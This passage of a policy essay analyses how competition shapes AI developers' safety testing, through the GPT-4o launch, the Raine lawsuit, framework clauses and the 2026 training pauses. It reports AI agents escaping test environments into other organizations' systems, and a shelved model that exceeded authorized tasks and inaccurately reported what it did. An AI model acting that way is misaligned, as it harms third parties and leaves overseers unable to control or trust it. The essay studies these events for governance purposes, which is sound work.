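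These companies faced much the same market and behaved differently, as the organizational view predicts. It is less clear that safety caused their commercial success. Waymo had a long head start and a very rich parent company, and Rose's findings on airlines suggest that money can make it easier to be safe. Cruise also shows how much can depend on the regulator. It was not careless in every respect, since it had kept two operators in its test cars when Uber had only one, but a state agency still had to take its driverless cars off California's roads.

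When a self-driving car hits someone or an airliner crashes, the accident is public, falls under a known agency, and usually leaves a record of which company was responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach should work best for AI products whose failures share these features. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model sold to hospitals, banks and programmers at once, because the developer decides to shorten its tests before any of those sectors' regulators are involved.

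## How AI developers have acted under competition, 2024 to 2026

Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly decide for themselves how much testing is enough. Outsiders learn about those decisions from leaks, lawsuits and company announcements, all of which come from people with a stake in how the decisions are seen. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Boeing or NASA, where investigators could demand documents.

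For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. With practical countermeasures, they put the chance at 10 percent or less, but still above 10 percent for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize beliefs, so they can't show how a particular developer behaves when a rival is close.

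### GPT-4o and Google's event

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present its competing Gemini models. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the death of their son, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in the year, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward because he had learned of Google's plans. They allege that OpenAI then squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

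The Raines did not witness any of this, and they rely on press reports for the one-week figure. The best support comes from people who worked at OpenAI. One employee said that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The complaint also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, as calling the testing "squeezed". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners on safety. The dispute is mainly about whether the teams left out anything important.

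The evidence that OpenAI was racing Google is weaker. The employees' remarks suggest that OpenAI had fixed the launch date before the tests were finished, but as quoted they don't mention a rival. The claim about Google comes from the plaintiffs. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that it was in the Raines' first complaint, and their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI "wanted to beat Google Gemini". In a later case, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes the haste to a fear that OpenAI was falling behind, but it repeats the remark about the party, so it adds little independent evidence. A launch one day before a competitor's event makes the allegation plausible, although a company might choose such a date just to take attention away from the competitor.

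If the allegations are true, this was corner-cutting, because OpenAI's staff knew of the safety measure and asked for time to carry it out. But it would be a poor example of a structural risk. OpenAI could have kept to its original schedule and let Google have the attention for a few months, though it might have lost some users. Google was going to present its models anyway, and if OpenAI had waited, a less careful company would not have released GPT-4o in its place.

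The organizational view fits the allegations better. NASA's managers left safety staff out of the discussions before Challenger's launch, whereas OpenAI's staff allegedly made their case and lost. Their alleged position is closer to that of the imaginary risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story, who had a title but could not delay anything. If Altman understood the staff's concerns, the allegations also support the fourth view, that someone knowingly took an unjustified risk.

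### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thinking when it should have ended the conversations and directed him to help. They sued in August 2025 and filed an amended complaint that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025).

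The amended complaint contains seven claims. Two allege strict product liability, one over the product's design and one over a failure to warn, and two more make the same accusations as negligence. The others are for violating California's unfair competition law, wrongful death, and harm that Adam could have sued over had he lived. Strict liability does not require proof that a company was careless. The Raines accuse Altman of a "reckless strategy". As in the Ford Pinto case, competition helps to explain the motive, but the plaintiffs could win on any of the seven claims without proving that OpenAI hurried because of Google.

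The connection between the hurried testing and Adam's death is also uncertain. The preparedness team assesses catastrophic risks, so its remark about squeezed testing probably did not concern conversations with a distressed teenager. Adam started using ChatGPT four months after the launch and died eleven months after it, so OpenAI had time to complete months of further tests. If it did not run them, its decision to keep selling the model matters at least as much as the rush in May 2024.

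Another two months of the same tests might not have revealed the problem either, if the Raines are right about how OpenAI first tested GPT-4o. They infer that it relied almost entirely on single messages, and they point to test results that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. In those results, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions sent one message at a time, but 73.5 percent in longer conversations.

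OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Leaving out the longer tests was corner-cutting if OpenAI knew about this weakness when it launched GPT-4o; otherwise, OpenAI failed to look for a danger and was at most negligent. Internal documents could settle the question if the case gets far enough for the Raines to obtain them.

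The Raines also allege that OpenAI changed its guidelines on self-harm to keep people using ChatGPT, a motive that has little to do with haste. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with instructions to let users in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and stay in the conversation. In February 2025, it took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take extra care instead.

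If that is right, the closest comparison is New York's garages, which passed dirty cars to keep their customers. Competition for users can weaken a safeguard even when nobody is in a hurry. But OpenAI could also have believed that a flat refusal would hurt someone in crisis. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that the company declined to comment on the specifics of the case and said it continuously refines its systems to protect users better.

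The claims about testing remain unproven, and the case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' case among them. By August another judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Another family sued over GPT-4o in October, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, eight months after OpenAI had removed the model from its consumer app.

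### Days instead of months

GPT-4o may have been part of a trend. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when it had once given them months. The newspaper's sources, mostly anonymous, attributed the change to competition.

OpenAI gave a different explanation for quicker tests. In a post that month, it wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up with the "faster cadence". It said it would also continue slower, expert-led "deep dives". Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on models that could cause severe harm, OpenAI runs the automated tests on every new model that might have dangerous capabilities. The deep dives can include laboratory studies and attacks by skilled red teams, but OpenAI's Safety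 Advisory Group can approve a model without asking for one.

A company that shortens its safety testing has not necessarily cut corners, because a computer may be able to run in an afternoon the same tests that used to take a team three weeks. Outsiders could check this by running both the quick tests and the old, slow ones on the same model and counting the dangers that only the slow ones revealed.

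More frequent releases can also weaken testing without anyone deciding to weaken it. If a company's experts can do 48 weeks of testing a year, each model gets 12 weeks when the company releases four models a year, but only four weeks when it releases 12. Rasmussen described this kind of drift, and competition could drive it by making frequent releases more valuable. The company could still hire more testers, so the *Financial Times* report supports the organizational view as well as the structural one.

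### When a rival drops its safeguards

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make severe harm more likely whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Before lowering its safeguards against that kind of danger, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

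OpenAI applies a version of the single-actor test to itself, expecting its caution to do less good once a careless rival has released a similar system. How much less good it does depends on where the danger comes from.

Suppose the rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing severe harm. OpenAI's system would have a 1 percent chance with its safeguards and a 10 percent chance without them. The table shows the total risk from both systems.

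| Source of the danger | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | OpenAI drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, who use whichever system will help them | 10% | 10% |
| The systems themselves, if each might independently do something nobody intended | 10.9% | 19% |

Criminals whom OpenAI turned away could use the rival's system instead, so OpenAI's safeguards against malicious users would not protect anyone. But a second system that might act dangerously by itself adds to the danger from the first. The Framework has separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models, but its clause on rivals does not distinguish between them. If OpenAI held itself to the condition about overall risk, the clause would mostly justify relaxing the safeguards against malicious users.

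The clause is stricter than the usual excuse that somebody else will do it anyway, because it requires a confirmed release, not just a fear of one. If two developers had the same clause, neither could lower its safeguards first or go below the other's level. But a release by a third developer with no such rule could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its level.

Under the Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but may summarize or redact it.

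In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

As Semafor describes it, this rule reflects only half of the structural argument, because it depends on how close a rival is but not on whether the rival is less careful. If two equally careful companies were level and both followed the rule, neither would have to pause, even if each would gladly have paused had the other agreed to.

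OpenAI and Anthropic also judge for themselves how dangerous or how close their rivals are, and each benefits from a judgment that lets it continue. Inside a company, dropping a firm pledge makes it harder for an employee to stop a training run, because she can no longer simply point to the rule. She has to win an argument about competitors, and she may know much less about them than the managers who want to continue.

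### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. Most of these stoppages followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments and into other organizations' computer systems. It is unclear whether haste contributed to those incidents.

| When | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
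| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |

In August, OpenAI stopped only some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. It continued smaller training runs to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A significant number of other projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

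Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. One reason was a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, was likely to reach the level of hacking ability that the Preparedness Framework calls "Critical".

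The Framework requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, as well as before its release, so OpenAI would have to pause development only if those safeguards were missing. Fortune describes this more directly, as a commitment to pause at that level. Some of the safeguards were evidently missing in August. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

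This is good evidence for the organizational view. OpenAI wrote the rule in 2025, when it had no model at the Critical level, and the rule later gave it a reason to slow down over a model that had not been involved in the July incident. Less encouragingly, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, a month before the pause. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

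The August pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and said it would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that same week.

The September pause began on the 20th, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. It repaired the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, two independent safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed further weaknesses they had found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according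 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts". It had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. By then it had discovered that its models, too, had broken into real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI said little about competitors when it explained its pauses. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, came closest to linking them to competition when he spoke of an urgent need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", Business Today reported. He was using other developers' progress to argue for better safety work. The same belief that rivals were making progress had led Anthropic to weaken its pledge in February.

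OpenAI's new monitoring may be a greater burden on the company than its two training pauses, which lasted 25 days in total. The monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If this applied to everything OpenAI trains and the company bought no extra chips, it would get about a sixth less training done, which over a year is equivalent to stopping for two months. A company that keeps up such monitoring when nobody is writing about its last incident would provide much stronger evidence of restraint than a short pause does.

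### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal reported that Jain also said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The newspaper called the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

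The timing was awkward for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference was the next day. The decision is hard to explain by a rival's launch, and it shows that managers in a close race can act on a bad test result. In that respect, it is the opposite of what the Raines allege about GPT-4o.

But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. Paying customers would have been among the first to suffer from GPT-6.1 Astra's faults. A business that uses an AI agent to update its accounts does not want the agent to open other programs without permission and then misreport what it did. The owners of the nuclear plants Hausman studied had a similar incentive, since neglecting safety could cost them money. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a profitable model that was dangerous only to people who weren't its customers.

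OpenAI also had other products, so it could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra more easily than a company that was depending on one model that year. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. An OpenAI spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

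### Restraint with rivals close behind

These decisions count against the strongest form of the structural view, that no developer in a close race can slow down without falling behind. OpenAI stopped twice and gave up a planned release, and it remained one of the leading developers. If it could spare 11 days in September 2026, it could probably have spared a few more weeks for GPT-4o in 2024. Google's event was a weak reason to hurry, even though OpenAI was a smaller company then.

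The more careful form of the structural view is still consistent with the evidence. It holds that developers respond to incentives, and the incidents of 2026 changed those incentives. After agents had broken into other companies' systems, another failure could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers, which made pausing more attractive relative to carrying on. If this is the whole explanation, the restraint should fade as people forget the incidents, much as Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while they continue.

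OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training within weeks of each other, and by mid-September the heads of both were publicly calling for a slower pace. A developer that pauses falls less far behind when a main rival pauses too. The two companies may have been responding to each other, as participants in the race experiment seemed to, or simply to similar incidents. Either way, the pauses do not show what a developer would do if its nearest rival did not slow down.

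The single-actor test also covers how much safer the public became, which differs between the two dangers that worried OpenAI. Its decision to stop training agents that might break into other people's systems clearly helped, because it removed that danger for as long as the pause lasted and no competitor's agents took their place. But if OpenAI had withheld Astra to keep a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, the benefit would have lasted only until another company released something similar with weaker safeguards.

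Evidence from a period without serious incidents would help to show how much of OpenAI's restraint in 2026 came from its rules and managers, and how much from the incidents. If it shelves another model a year after its last serious incident, while a competitor is launching one, its rules and managers will deserve much of the credit. If it instead lowers its safeguards and cites the competitor, as the clause in its Framework allows, the incidents will look like the main reason.

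## What the classification is used for

A rushed release can fit all four views, because they partly answer different questions: whether anyone wanted the harm, whether a competitor would have caused it anyway, how the company came to skip the test, and what its managers knew. So one classification can be better than another only for a particular purpose. People classify AI risks to choose remedies, decide who is responsible, and count and rank the risks.

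### Remedies for a shortened test

In the earlier example, an imaginary developer cut the testing of its power-grid agent from eight weeks to four when a rival announced a launch, which led to a blackout. People who see the blackout as an accident will want better technical standards for testing. Those who see it as a structural risk will want coordination among rivals, those who see it as an organizational failure will want audits and a stronger safety culture, and those who take the fourth view will want liability.

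A technical standard would list the tests a power-grid agent has to pass. A standard alone would not have prevented this blackout, because the developer already knew how to run the test it dropped. But the other remedies depend on one. An auditor needs something to check the company's work against, a judge needs some idea of what a careful developer does, and rivals who agree to slow down have to agree on what the extra time is for.

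The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appealed for coordination in July 2026, as did "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. No company can carry out the other two proposals alone, as one would expect on the structural view.

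If the organizational view is right, an agreement on pace would give the developer its four weeks back, but managers who do not take testing seriously might spend them adding features. Amodei's evaluators could help, since they would be in the building to notice how the time was used.

Some evidence suggests that experts think races are tractable. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that practical countermeasures would lower the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe from 16.6 percent to 7 percent. That estimate fell by more than half, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by less than half. Competitive dynamics started lower than the other two, so the difference cannot be explained by Saeri and colleagues' warning that higher risks have more room to fall. The result still calls for caution because the survey described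 the countermeasures in a single sentence. Each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and one who imagined a working treaty had already assumed that most of the problem was solved.

One of the experts did propose that developers set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, and use it to police one another, set minimum standards and share safety research. They would have reason to, because a disaster at one company could bring a public backlash against all of them. The expert was less sure that anything similar would work between countries.

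Illinois Senate Bill 315 is a current example of the audit approach. If the structural view is right, the most important feature of an audit is whether competitors have to undergo it too. A developer that voluntarily pays for a thorough audit bears a cost that its rivals avoid. A legal requirement acts as a form of coordination by removing that disadvantage, at least among the companies it covers. It does less to address competition from a foreign rival that doesn't sell its product where the law applies.

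An audit can also make the fourth view easier to apply, because a manager who has read an auditor's warning can no longer claim ignorance. Robbie Miller's email similarly weakened that excuse at Uber. Some companies might prefer not to have such a warning on file, which is another reason to make audits compulsory.

For liability, the nearest example is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A company is generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence roughly separates honest ignorance from corner-cutting. It would protect a developer that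 missed a fault because nobody had invented a test for it, but not one that cancelled a test that would have found the fault.

The directive does not require proof of fault, so liability does not depend on whether the fourth view is right about the managers' state of mind. The structural view raises a harder problem, because even having to pay for the whole loss may not make a company wait, as the earlier example of two racing developers showed. Under the directive, the developer might pay much less than the loss it caused, since the directive covers death, injury and damage to private property but not a business's lost income, which could be much of the cost of a blackout.

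So a remedy drawn from one view is usually weaker, but not useless, if another view is right. Whether it binds the developer's rivals seems to matter more than which view inspired it. A standard, audit or liability rule that applies to every competitor removes part of the advantage of carelessness, while a voluntary version relies on the company's own culture. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of its own expert survey, also concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. That conclusion is an inference from how severe the experts thought the risks were, because the survey did not ask which remedies would work.

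The worst mistake would be to apply a remedy for one company to a problem all companies share. If a court ruined the developer of the power-grid agent and left its rivals alone, the utility would buy its next agent from a company that had also tested for only four weeks. The reverse mistake is slower and less visible. Governments could spend years negotiating a treaty on the pace of AI development while a company with a long lead kept skipping tests it had time to run.

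### Who is responsible

Prosecutors in the Tempe case had to decide whom to blame for a death. Policymakers more often want to know who should prevent the next one, and the answers can differ. For example, a new safety manager may have a duty to fix a problem that her predecessor caused.

Saeri and colleagues asked the forward-looking question using the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

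Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most of them. Members of the public whom AI affects indirectly usually received a 2 or 3, although the experts thought that they and the users of AI were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues point out that this gap is normal. Airline passengers are most at risk in a crash, but nobody expects them to inspect the engines. However, aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible people act, and comparable rules for AI are new or missing.

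The experts held developers responsible, but their ratings do not refute the structural view, because they rated developers as a group. A group can greatly reduce a risk that no single member could reduce much, as was true of the factories that poisoned the river.

The study's definition of responsibility also combines three things that don't always go together in a race: whether an actor ought to act, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. A developer with four close and equally careless rivals ought to finish its tests and is able to, but finishing them might barely change the danger to the public. Someone who holds the fourth view will care most about the first two facts, while someone who holds the structural view will care most about the last. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask separately who could act, who should,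 and whose action would be pivotal. Separate ratings would have come close to having a panel of experts apply the single-actor test.

Of the panel's experts who named their type of employer, only 4 percent worked for a leading AI company and about 5 percent for a government, so the panel mostly assigned responsibility to other people. Its judgement may still be right, but a panel of AI executives or of regulators might have assigned more responsibility to the other group.

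Sharing responsibility between developers and governments can give the public two layers of protection, but Saeri and colleagues worry that it can also produce an "accountability sink", in which everyone is partly responsible and nobody acts. Competition makes this more likely because it affects both groups. Developers who fear losing ground have a reason to lobby for weaker rules, and governments that fear losing ground to other countries have a reason to agree. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that laws and treaties might become necessary because neither group has much incentive to slow down.

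One expert on the panel thought that a company that lobbies to undermine regulation becomes far more responsible for what follows. This is a useful addition to the structural view, because a company cannot blame the incentives it faces if it has paid to keep them in place.

### Is a race a risk or a cause of risks?

The Delphi study took its 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,700 risks collected from 74 earlier frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. The repository groups risks into seven domains. Competitive dynamics, one of the 24, belongs to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with unemployment and pollution from data centres.

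Other researchers classify races differently. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treat races as an "amplifier" that makes all three more likely and more severe. They also count accidents and corporate indifference to known dangers as amplifiers, so three of the four views of corner-cutting roughly match amplifiers rather than main categories. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses competition under market failures, which explain why companies leave dangers unaddressed but are not themselves pathways to harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list competitive deployment and organizational failure as separate pathways to catastrophe, alongside misuse and misalignment. They add that the pathways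 can interact and may need different safeguards.

In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham reports that Slattery himself describes competition as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". That is a good description, but it makes competitive dynamics an awkward item on a list that also includes the risks they create.

Suppose AI systems cause ten serious incidents in a year. Criminals misuse a model in six of them, and a system malfunctions in the other four. In five of the ten (three cases of misuse and two malfunctions), the developer had dropped a test to keep up with a rival.

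| Heading | Incidents, if each can go under several headings | Incidents, if each goes under one heading |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | 3 |
| Malfunction | 4 | 2 |
| Competitive dynamics | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

The middle column adds up to 15, although there were only ten incidents. The right-hand column has the correct total, but an official using it to decide how much to spend on stopping criminals would see only half of the misuse cases.

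Both problems affect the Delphi study. The repository's compilers coded each risk under the single most relevant heading, which is the method of the right-hand column. But the experts who rated the headings did not separate causes from effects. One cited the suicide of Adam Raine when rating competitive dynamics, reasoning that competition had led developers to make chatbots that keep people talking. The same death would also fit the study's definitions of toxic content, which includes harmful advice, and overreliance, which includes emotional dependence. Another raised the ratings for competitive dynamics after concluding that catastrophes from cutting corners on safety could be traced back to it. A third gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it leads to races, which lead to unsafe systems. A disaster caused this way could count under three headings.

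Adding up the estimates would be a mistake. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. But if all of the estimates referred to the same few disasters, the chance could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a total and warn readers not to infer one.

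The experts' ranking needs careful interpretation even when its figures aren't added together. Competitive dynamics came joint first with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the fifth risk was only 0.05 points behind. Only people with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity, and just 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. The 95 percent interval around their 16.6 percent estimate runs from 12.0 to 21.6 percent, and it reflects disagreement among respondents, not the chance that all of them are wrong. When all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. Perhaps people asked about their greatest concerns think of disasters before they think of the causes.

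### Separate fields, and a case for short lists

A database can avoid double counting by giving each incident one row and recording its causes in separate columns. Here are four cases from earlier sections, with columns for the event, what people intended or knew, the organization and the incentive.

| Case | Event | Intent and knowledge | Organization | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Test car killed a pedestrian | No wish to harm; a manager had warned of frequent accidents | No safety manager; second operator removed | Rival far ahead, according to the press |
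| Challenger, 1986 | Booster joint failed | Disputed | Safety staff left out of key discussions | Promised flight rate; perhaps Ariane |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Anthrax leaked | No sign that anyone intended it | Procedural failure, poor maintenance | No commercial rival |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Software pushed the nose down | Boeing knew of a simulated failure that its pilot judged catastrophic | Regulator had delegated checks to Boeing staff | Airbus A320neo; discount promised to Southwest |

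A researcher can count the rows for these disasters that involved a rival, and the total is still four. She can also look for companies that faced similar incentives but were organized differently, which is the comparison needed to assess the organizational view. However, that requires data on companies that stayed safe, which incident databases rarely include.

Parts of this system already exist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker of reported AI incidents that classifies cause, type of harm and severity separately. Its repository has a second taxonomy, which sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. With a separate column for incentives, an incident could be classed under both competition and cyberattacks. Most corner-cutting falls between intentional and unintentional, so a column for intent would work better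 with the Model Penal Code's grades of culpability than with "yes" or "no".

The incentive column would be the hardest to fill in, because companies seldom say that they skipped a test because of a rival. For Tempe, there would be nothing to enter from the official investigation, and the entry above comes from press reports with mostly anonymous sources. Unless the database marks which entries are only allegations, a researcher could count journalists' guesses as findings.

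Separate columns also take more work, which is the best argument for keeping a short list of risks. In the Delphi study, an expert who answered everything about a single risk gave 30 answers, covering its severity in two scenarios, the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor, and the vulnerability of 14 industries. Asking about each risk twice, once with strong competition and once without, would have doubled that number, and fewer experts might have stayed for all three rounds.

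Putting a problem on a short list also gets it noticed. If competition were only a column in a database instead of an item on the list, there would have been no 16.6 percent figure to report, and a minister with time to read one page might never learn that experts worry about it. Krueger objected to the division into accident and misuse partly because it left out the incentives behind both.

Health statisticians publish one list of deaths by disease and another by risk factor, so lung cancer appears on the first and smoking on the second. They don't add the two lists together, because the same death can be counted on both. Researchers could likewise rank the harms AI might cause on one list and the conditions that make those harms more likely on another. Competitive pressure would go on the second list, with poor safety culture and weak regulation, and the ranking would help governments decide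 which of the three to work on first.
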